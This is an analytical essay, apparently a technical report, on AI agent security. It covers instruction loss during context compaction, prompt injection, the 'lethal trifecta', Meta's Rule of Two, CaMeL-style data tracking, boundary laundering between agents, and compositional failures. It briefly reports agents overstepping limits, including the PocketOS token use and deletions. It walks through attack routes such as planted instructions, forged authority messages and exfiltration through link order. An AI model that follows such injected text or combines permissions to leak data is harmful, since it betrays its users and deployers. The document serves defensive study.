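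Whether an instruction survives compaction can depend on where the user puts it, because some products already protect certain text. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. Instruction files in subfolders return only when the agent next reads a file that triggers them, so a rule stored there may be missing until then. Cloudflare's agent software puts lasting information in the system prompt, separate from the conversation it compacts. Tom's Hardware notes that the MEMORY.md file in OpenClaw effectively survives compaction. Yue's agent wrote her rule into that file after the deletion.

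Pinning works only for rules that the harness can extract as a quotable sentence. The finance manager never said that the agent mustn't email suppliers, so there would be nothing to pin, however obvious the limit seemed to her. When a message in the recent conversation falsely claimed the operator's authority to replace the rule, pinning failed in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as one that conversation can't override reduced the failure rate to 10%. Chen argues that the remaining failures can't be eliminated while the operator's authority is only text in the context, because the model can't reliably tell a real update from a forged one. A genuine change would have to arrive through a separate channel that outsiders can't write to.

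A deployer with many rules may also run out of protected space. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases of this kind. In 25 of them, a harness using ordinary pinning called the model with some of the active rules missing. When the harness first checked whether all the active rules would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. Someone must then split the task or make more room before work can continue. That delay is probably worth it for a payment rule, but a deployer may judge differently for a rule about the format of a report.

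A pinned rule is still text, and the model may fail to follow it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the agent treats instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and that blocking an action whatever the model decides requires a hook, which is code that runs before the tool call. Santos-Grueiro also recommends a check outside the model that compares each proposed action with the rules. A block on the payment tool is one such check. It would be much harder to write one for an instruction such as "be careful with our oldest suppliers", because following it depends on the model's judgement, so the instruction has to reach the model.

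## How permitted steps add up to an outcome nobody permitted

A block on the payment tool works whatever the model outputs, but many harmful outcomes don't depend on any single tool that a manager would think to block. Suppose a supplier is about to renegotiate its contract and wants to know what the company pays a competing supplier. Those prices are in a shared folder that the finance manager can open. She has given the office agent three permissions, each for a good reason.

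| Permission | Why she approved it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | To learn which invoice replaces which | Text by outsiders enters the context |
| Read shared files | To compare the scanned invoices | The competitor's prices can enter the context |
| Send mail | To ask suppliers about unexplained invoices | Anything in the context can leave the company |

None of the three can take the prices outside the company on its own. Together they let the agent open the competitor's contract and copy its prices into a reply to the supplier. The supplier's email might ask for a comparison, or the model might produce one to explain a disputed amount. The file server would log an authorised user opening a file, and the mail server would log the same user sending a message. The manager never approved sending contract terms to an outsider, because she was never given that choice.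 OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point, that a valid credential might give access to a system but doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

### Twelve tools, 1,320 sequences

If the office agent has 12 tools, the manager has 12 permissions to consider. But the agent can combine those tools into 132 ordered pairs (12 × 11) and 1,320 ordered triples (12 × 11 × 10), even if it uses each tool only once. Order matters because an agent that reads the price list before writing to the supplier can leak the prices, whereas one that writes first can't. A thirteenth tool adds one permission, 24 pairs and 396 triples.

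Most of these sequences are harmless, and nobody would review them one by one. To count the ways information could leak, it is enough to count pairs of tools. If seven tools can bring information into the context and five can send it out of the company, there are 7 × 5 = 35 routes out through the context. A fixed script would use only the routes written into it, but an agent's model chooses a route while it works, so every route the permissions allow is available in every session.

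Checking permissions or tool calls one at a time therefore doesn't check the sequence as a whole. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) treats security as a property of everything an agent's plan does from start to finish. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) also locates the risk in the whole series of steps, giving the example of a bill payment that outside text gradually redirects.

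### The confused deputy

Programmers ran into a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The company also kept its billing records in that directory.

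Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority to do what someone without that authority wants.

Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. Programmers could have made it reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. They added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some applications needed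 more than two.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, tokens that each identify one object and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have the debugging output written there.

In the invoice task, the agent can act on a request in the supplier's email with the authority of the manager's login. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists this confusion across tools among the typical weaknesses of agents. Capabilities only partly solve the problem for agents. The compiler's code determined which capability it used for which purpose, but an agent's model makes that choice after reading the email. Keeping the rights separate doesn't help much if the supplier's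 text can influence which one the model uses.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

The harness joins the system prompt, the manager's request and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part came from, and the model has learned to give some parts more weight, but nothing forces it to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they can't reliably rank those instructions by source. An email that an agent should only summarise can therefore change what the agent does next.

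Willison named attacks that exploit this "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also relies on mixing trusted and untrusted content. Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it, without ever prompting the agent directly.

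Prompt injection makes the 35 routes more dangerous. An agent sorting invoices would rarely have a reason to open a competitor's contract and then write to a supplier. An outsider who wants the prices can plant an instruction to do both, and needs only one of the routes to work.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to read the private data and send it to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. A single tool can provide all three. For example, a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub could read public messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

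Willison advises avoiding the combination, but this rules out a lot of useful work. For example, an assistant that reads incoming mail and answers it from the user's files has all three properties. He addresses users as well as developers because a vendor can close a leak in its own product but can't protect people who themselves connect tools from several sources.

One objection is that engineers live with imperfect materials all the time. An article in *The Economist* in September 2025 compared AI builders with Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust their iron and so built in redundancy. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, replies that an attacker goes looking for the weak spot, which bad iron doesn't do. If a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

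1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker has about the same chance of getting through after 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure would need fewer.

Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which began reaching personal accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. Hostile text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's security chief said the mode was meant for people at higher risk, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

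It is difficult to prevent every data leak by restricting an agent's individual actions, because permitted actions can combine to cause one. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could include images stored on outside servers. Opening a message contacted the outside server and could leak data. Anthropic's chat assistant could visit only certain web addresses, including links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed that the order in which it followed permitted links could spell out private information, and he recovered a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the assistant from following such links.

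Anthropic now claims that its models themselves resist the attacks. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens proposed actions in place of the user. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if only the scenarios were independent, the bound rises to about 4%. Willison would like to see independent confirmation, and doubts that any such screening could recognise a hostile software package that the agent has an ordinary reason to install. The result is good evidence that attacks have become much harder, but it doesn't justify dropping the restrictions for data whose loss would seriously harm a company.

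### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Under the rule, until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs (A), it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and it can change state or communicate externally (C). If a task needs all three without a fresh context, the agent needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. C is broader than Willison's third property because it includes changes such as deleting a record or making a payment, so the rule also covers sabotage.

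Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. Applied to the invoice task, it gives the manager three ways to do without constant supervision.

| Property removed | Meta's email assistant | Office agent | What the manager gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Reads no mail or scans from suppliers | Learning which invoice replaces which |
| B | Works in a test environment without sensitive data | Has no access to the ledger | Finding duplicates at all |
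| C | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Lists duplicates and drafts emails | Having the agent void entries and write to suppliers |

She loses least by removing C, which turns the agent into an assistant that prepares work for her. Meta accepts that the rule fits some uses people want badly, such as background processes in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent may also switch configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web without access to anything sensitive, then gains access to internal systems but loses the ability to communicate. Text from the web would still be in its context, so it should also lose the ability to change records in those systems.

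Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good step but thinks Meta's own email example shows where it falls short. One weak point is the idea of a trusted sender, because a colleague may forward a supplier's message or an attacker may take over a friend's account. The rule also treats each property as present or absent, so access to one folder of scans counts the same as access to every contract the company holds.

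Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two covers combinations that arise without an attacker. At PocketOS, no outsider had told the agent to use the token it found. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't address problems such as agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges, and warns that a user may confirm an action blindly.

### Permissions that end with the task

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have no more rights than its work requires. Google's *Focus on Agents* treats it as an upper limit for agents, and recommends also adapting an agent's use of its rights to the specific request and to trusted information about the context. For the invoice task, the harness could limit the mail search to the suppliers concerned, open the folder of scans but not the contracts, and allow replies only to those suppliers. With three reading tools and one sending tool, 3 routes remain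 instead of 35, and none starts at the contracts folder. The information must be trusted because a supplier's email could otherwise cause the harness to widen the agent's rights.

Credentials that expire with each task prevent an agent from combining permissions across tasks, but only if the harness also clears the agent's context and any stored notes. If Monday's job requires reading contracts and Tuesday's requires sending external email, an agent that holds both permissions throughout could email the contracts out on either day. If the permissions expire but the context or notes remain, the agent could still send out on Tuesday the prices it noted on Monday.

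Some tasks need the dangerous combination. If the manager wants the agent to answer suppliers' questions about their own contracts, the agent has to read outsiders' mail, open confidential files and send replies within one task. Limiting its tools can't prevent a leak without also preventing a proper answer, because both use the same tools.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, controls where data can go as well as which tools run. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Following the description by Nikolaou and colleagues, the invoice task would go like this:

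1. The privileged model reads only the manager's request. It writes a short program that searches the ledger, fetches the suppliers' emails, finds the number of the replaced invoice, voids that entry and writes to the supplier.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails and other results as variables, whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. To find the invoice number, the interpreter passes an email to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
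4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The supplier's email can't add a step, because the program existed before the interpreter fetched the email. But the email can still change a value, for example by giving a false invoice number or another address for the reply. The labels are meant to catch this kind of attack.

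Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the general rule for labels. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y,

where ℓ is a label and ⊔ combines two labels into the stricter result. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. For permitted readers, the combination is the overlap of the two lists. Suppose the manager and the director may read the competitor's contract, and the manager and the supplier may read the email thread. Only the manager may then read a text that draws on both. A policy that allows messages only to permitted readers would stop that text from going to the supplier, whichever of the 1,320 sequences had produced it.

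CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a long task may fail near the end. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before the interpreter runs it. It works out the paths the program could take and tests rules against all of them, such as

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and rewrites the program. The check may also reject safe programs, because it allows for more loop repetitions than may occur.

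A tracker protects only the information it follows. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL's labels could miss information revealed when the program skips a step, and that its loop for retrying failed programs ran outside the tracking. They built an alternative, Randori, with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow every value.

### What the tracking costs

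Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier defences of this kind reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policy checks. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
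|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. The test had only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are above 20 percentage points. But completions fell by a similar amount with TypeGuard, another system that enforces such policies, from 15 of AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks to 8.

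Even without the checks, separating the two models stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, so the checks seem hardly worth adding there. But in about two thirds of the benchmark's banking cases, the attack needs a tool that the planned program would never call, so planning before reading is enough to defeat it. AgentDojo, from 2024, also predates CaMeL. An attacker who knew CaMeL's design would target the values in the program, and a company with valuable data should expect such attackers.

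Part of Randori's advantage comes from endorsement, in which the program explicitly marks untrusted data as trustworthy before the agent reads it. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of 48 tasks with endorsement and 26 without it, still more than the 18 CaMeL completed with its checks on. Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies, but an attacker has replaced the contents. Without endorsement the attack fails, but the agent also can't complete the task when the file is genuine. Garby and colleagues note that other systems fail on similar cases, and regard this as a limit of data tracking in general. Labels can show that an amount came from a supplier's invoice but not that the invoice is genuine, and accounts departments have to act on such documents every day.

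Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. It compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one whose risky actions would, in practice, all need someone's approval. They instead counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent finished without needing any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%. Basic tracking raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES, an earlier system that hides untrusted data in variables, reached 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It has the policies available when it plans, and it can prompt the user to endorse a document once, so endorsing an email that lists ten jobs replaces ten separate approvals.

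This correction is fair where approval is the real alternative, although the researchers tested their own system on a model that is now old. It also assumes that approvals serve only to stop attacks. Kolluri and colleagues accept that tracking can't prevent an agent from misreading a task. If the manager's own request leads the agent to void the wrong entries, the mistake may involve no untrusted data, so the policy lets the calls through. Some of the approvals that tracking removes might have caught that mistake.

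### When protected agents pass work to each other

If the office agent hands the mail to a sub-agent, protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without data policies on three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

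The coordinator and the database agent followed their programs. But the coordinator put the summary into the text of its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore trusted the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of several agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data.

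The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent plans without seeing the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% is so small that the case for the new protocol rests mainly on the attack constructed for the paper. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest of the five models tested. It works only if every agent in the chain keeps data and instructions apart, which a deployer can't easily ensure when one of the agents belongs to another organisation.

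## Whether control can erode when no single part fails

Three CaMeL agents, each protected separately, still leaked job applicants' data. Sometimes an accident like this may happen without any part breaking, though engineers usually look for one that did. The argument is that a user can lose control over what an agent system does even when every part of it passes its own check.

### The argument and an invented case

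The argument has three premises.

1. The model's next action depends on the whole assembled context, not on any one item in it.
2. Different people write the parts of the system, including that context, at different times, and they check each part separately.
3. The user's limit applies to the whole course of action, including its effects in other systems.

If these premises hold, separate checks guarantee that the agent stays within the limit only when

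C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ C_n ⇒ L,

where C_i means that part i passes its check and L means that the course of action stays within the user's limit. Nothing in the premises makes this implication true. Somebody has to design the checks so that together they add up to the limit, and the people who wrote them may not have known what the limit would be. The argument concludes only that all the checks can pass while the agent breaks the limit. It doesn't establish how often this happens.

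Suppose the deployer has blocked the office agent's payment tool, so enforcing the finance manager's rule no longer depends on the model following it. The accounting system also has a tool for approving invoices.

| Part | Who set it up, and when | Result of its own check |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay nothing without asking me" | The manager, this morning | The rule is in the context, word for word |
| Block on the payment tool | The deployer, last month | The agent can't call the tool |
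| Approval tool, described as "marks an invoice as checked" | The connector's developer, last year | The tool does what the description says |
| Friday payment run | An accountant, two years ago | It pays all approved invoices and no others |
| Model | The vendor, in spring | It uses tools as their descriptions explain |

The agent finds that two of the suspect invoices are genuine and marks them as approved to record that it has checked them. On Friday the accounting system pays both, although nobody has asked the manager. The agent never calls the payment tool, and every part does what its author intended.

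### Perrow and Leveson

Safety researchers studied accidents of this kind long before AI agents existed. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in a 1984 book. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains that the theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, says his criterion for such a "system accident" is that the designers had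 not anticipated how the failures would interact.

Perrow's accidents still begin with failures, however trivial. The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen without any. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as specified in its requirements. By this definition, the Mars Polar Lander crashed without a failure. When the spacecraft extended its legs during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers hadn't considered how the two would interact.

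Leveson treats such accidents as a problem of inadequate control over interactions. Her accident model, STAMP, describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers that act on other parts and receive feedback from them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the associated method of analysis to AI. An analyst maps the controllers, then looks for actions that would be unsafe to omit, to take unnecessarily or to take at the wrong time. A loss can follow even when every component in the loop works properly. In the invoice case, approving the invoice was unsafe because of the payment run, but the tool returned only "approved", so the agent had no feedback showing that payment was due on Friday.

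Dulac and colleagues reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. The company could similarly hold approved invoices for a day and send the manager a list. The delay and the list would protect her against many unforeseen routes to a payment.

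It is uncertain how well these methods carry over to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters, leaves the question open and warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries it sets. The more detailed the analysis, the more easily people mistake a system that passes it for a safe one. An analyst who left the Friday payment run out of the diagram would have found nothing wrong with the office agent.

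### Compounding error

A more familiar explanation for trouble in long tasks is that small errors add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects a mistake, the chance that a 20-step task succeeds is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Real agents can do better, because they sometimes notice and repair an error, or worse, because one error can make the next more likely. In Bousetouane's example, a summariser leaves out a critical warning, so the next agent works from an incomplete summary.

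Every unsuccessful run of this kind includes at least one failed step, so making the steps more reliable helps. At 99.9% reliability per step, the 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time. In the invoice case, every step already succeeds, so greater reliability would not help. The remedy there is to change how approval and payment interact.

### How far the premises hold

The premise about context has reasonable support. In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) dissected a working agent system for a university course and found that she could describe every significant design choice as a decision about what the model would read. She writes that these decisions were "made at different times, often by different hands", which also supports the second premise. Her evidence is one engineer's teaching exercise, not a survey. Bousetouane tested the influence of context more directly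 by keeping the model fixed and varying whether the context was poor, structured or hardened. Better grounding in source material predicted fewer invented facts, and better guardrails predicted more resistance to manipulation. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai and used the company's software to measure the results, so these findings need independent replication.

A hard block doesn't depend on context, so where it can express the user's whole limit, the argument doesn't apply and the deployer should use the block. "Pay nothing" turned out not to be such a limit, because approval was another way to pay.

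Separate checking is common, and it is sound if the individual properties together guarantee that the limit holds. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two systems, AgentVerify and AgentProof, that verify each property, such as memory integrity or correct tool use, separately and then combine the results. Developers can change one part without verifying everything again, and specialists can audit their own areas. AgentProof works this way across four agent frameworks. The survey also points to a gap in existing systems. The rules they cover best constrain what an agent does and when, but don't require an identifier it supplies, such as an account number, to be genuine.

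The third premise is too broad. A ban on emailing anyone outside the company applies to each email, so a check on each email can enforce it. A limit on how much the agent may disclose or spend in total applies to all its actions together. The argument is strongest for total limits, and for ordinary prohibitions when the prohibited effect can come about indirectly, as the payments did.

### Hindsight

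After any accident, an investigator can name a part that should have been different. In the invoice case, the tool's description left out the payment run, and nobody had put a hard check on that run. The missing check could count as the faulty part. RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, an analysis of an aviation example, notes that the interface between two parts can properly be considered a part of the system. If so, every accident has a faulty part, because the interface can always be blamed.

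But under Leveson's definition, a part hasn't failed if it did everything its design required. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, for example, the brakes haven't failed. Similarly, the connector's developer had to describe the tool for every customer, including those without a Friday payment run. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's 2004 paper, adds that investigators choose where to stop tracing an accident back, and usually choose a convenient point. The company could have prevented these payments by rewriting the description, changing the payment run or withholding the approval tool, so the fact that one of these changes would have worked doesn't identify the cause.

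But this reply makes the original claim too easy to defend. By Leveson's definition, a component with no specified or assumed requirements can't fail. Few people write precise requirements for a language model's judgement, so a vendor could excuse almost any behaviour by saying that the model broke none. "No part failed" is informative only if somebody wrote adequate requirements before the accident. It also doesn't clear the people involved. If the deployer had agreed to make the manager's rule effective, it failed to do so, even though all the software worked.

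### The summariser as culprit

In the compaction experiments, the summariser seems to be the one faulty part, since the violations stopped once Chen put the dropped rule back into the summary. Later work supports this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which compaction had occurred. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated, and another model judged that the summaries had dropped 19% of them. The figure was 36.8% for constraints that excluded something from the scope of the task. A second judge put the overall loss at 24.5%. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports the same kind of loss and offers, as a partial remedy, a tool that extracts such constraints.

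One defence of the no-single-failure argument is that the summariser did its job of shortening the text. Chen writes that compaction "has been engineered for the wrong objective", which is a fault in the requirement. A second, weak defence is that a missing rule isn't enough to cause harm, since Santos-Grueiro saw no unsafe proposal in 90 runs. A part can be faulty, as worn brakes are, without being enough to cause harm on its own.

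The objection largely succeeds. Once vendors know that summaries drop many of the limits users set, any summariser should be required to keep those limits, and losing one should count as a component failure. The compaction results are therefore better evidence of one badly specified part than of control eroding when no part fails.

### Better models

A more capable model might work out the user's overall limit from the whole situation, regardless of how the parts were checked. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In its test, individually permitted actions could together disclose more than a user had agreed to. An agent running Qwen3-30B, a small open model, broke the overall limit in 22 of 60 runs, but one running Gemma-4 never did. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no violations in 100 runs of three tasks, and when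 a request was deliberately vague, it asked what the user meant. Such violations will probably become rarer as models improve.

But a model can infer a limit only from what it can find out. Even an excellent model could not learn about the Friday payment run from the manager's rule or the tool description. It might investigate or ask her before approving anything if it had reason to suspect that approval had further effects.

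Finding no violations in a small sample also does not rule out a high violation rate. Two of the three tasks in the Claude audit had ten runs each, so the true violation rate on each could be as high as 26% (the upper 95% bound). On the third, with 80 runs, the bound was 3.7%. Pandey and colleagues point out that this agent was safe because the model behaved well, not because a monitor caught anything, and that the next model may behave differently. A deployer who relies on the model's good judgement therefore has to retest the agent whenever the model changes.

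### Ordinary misconfiguration

Many recorded incidents can be explained without a theory of how parts of a system interact. Separating the databases at Replit and narrowing the token's permissions at PocketOS would have removed the most direct route to each deletion. Describing these cases as failures of the whole system could distract a company from repairs it can make quickly.

This objection holds for the incidents known so far, because none of them clearly shows a failure in which every part met adequate requirements. The closest case is the IT-support agent that pieced together a confidential reorganisation without breaking any policy, and the only account of it comes from the person who ran the test. Interaction accidents may be under-recorded, because an investigator who finds a token with overly broad permissions has little reason to keep looking. This possibility makes it unclear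 how common such accidents are, but it isn't evidence that they are common.

### Adding one update at a time

An experiment can separate the two views by changing one component of a safely working system and keeping everything else fixed. If a single part is at fault, it should cause trouble even when it is the only change. If the interaction is at fault, each change should be safe alone and unsafe only when combined.

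Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, ran this experiment on agents whose harness stores new memories, revises its own prompts and adds tools as the agent gains experience. In their example of the danger, one update adds Bob to a group whose members may use the bank accounts on a list, and another adds an account to that list. Bob gains access to that account only when both updates are made.

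For each request and each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of the agent: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the first three versions were safe and the agent could still complete its task with each single update. They defined a compositional failure as a violation that appeared only with both updates and that they could confirm from the agent's actions. They did the same with sets of three updates, requiring all seven smaller configurations to be safe. Every test used Qwen3-32B, and no attacker was involved.

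| Benchmark | Unsafe only as a pair | Unsafe only as a set of three |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few cases to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

These 43 pairs and 18 sets of three are the most direct evidence that changes that are acceptable separately can be unsafe together. A developer who tested each update alone would have accepted all of them. Testing every pair would still have missed the problem in the sets of three.

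The percentages are weak evidence about deployed agents, and Zhang and colleagues don't offer them as estimates of prevalence. The AgentDojo requests were all variants of one refund calculation, and every pair combined the same new tool with a memory or prompt update, so the 22 failures are not independent. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so an update that occasionally fails on its own could pass when tested alone and then fail by chance in the joint test. Inspecting the agent's actions partly guards against this, but repeating each configuration many times would be a stronger safeguard.

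The new tool alone did not cause the failures, because the agent also had it in one of the safe versions and did not use it until the other update was added. A sceptic could still call the tool the faulty part. In Agent Security Bench, each added tool could take a consequential action that the task didn't require, so withholding it would have prevented the failures there. Withholding such tools is sensible, and this supports the case for least privilege.

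### Testing whole courses of action

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. The proof constructs two agents that are each safe on every input when they work alone but unsafe when they work together. This rules out a general guarantee that safe agents form a safe system, but it doesn't show that ordinary pairs of agents behave this way.

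The Qwen3-30B agent that over-disclosed in 22 of 60 runs still did so in 20 of 60 after Pandey and colleagues added a guard that compared each action with the task's declared purpose. A guard that kept a running total of what the agent had disclosed reduced this to none, and it blocked none of the 120 harmless runs used as controls. The running total is a single component, so in hindsight one could call its absence the fault. But it worked because it covered the whole run, and no improvement to the first guard could have done that without changing what it checked.

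A monitor can miss a violation even when it watches a complete run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers one free slot when she has an ordinary meeting and a different one when she has a confidential interview. Each offer looks harmless on its own, and only comparing the two runs shows that the choice depends on her private reason. They prove that a monitor can't detect any violation of this kind if it sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The nine language models they tested almost never flagged a violation when judging single steps, but eight of them caught every case when they saw both runs.

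*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), another survey, reports that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, such as the one between an agent and its tools, while real failures cross several. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend judging safety over whole interactions, and restricting the agent's actions or suspending updates to its memory when risk builds up.

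Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With n stored versions each of memory, prompts and tools, there are 3n² + n³ combinations that include at least two of the three. For n = 10 that is 1,300, and one more version of any of them adds 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records which stored items have influenced the current decision and checks the proposed action only when those items complete a known or predicted combination. They compared it with other methods on the 157 AgentDojo pairs.

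| Method | Failures remaining | Tasks completed | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 22 | Not reported | None |
| Retest the whole harness after each update (SHE) | 6 | 57.3% | 77 s |
| Retest only the behaviour an update may affect (HarnessLens) | 8 | 52.9% | 34 s |
| Check every action | 1 | 58.6% | 104 s |
| Check when a combination is complete | 2 | 59.2% | 33 s |

The monitor's developers tested it on failures they had identified themselves, so its lead over the other methods may be smaller on other failures. SHE's result matters more for the general question because SHE does test the whole harness and still missed 6 of the 22 failures. A test run exposes only the interactions that happen during it. If the company had tested its entire invoice system from Monday to Thursday, it would have seen the agent approve two genuine invoices and no money leave the account.

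## What human approval of an agent's steps achieves

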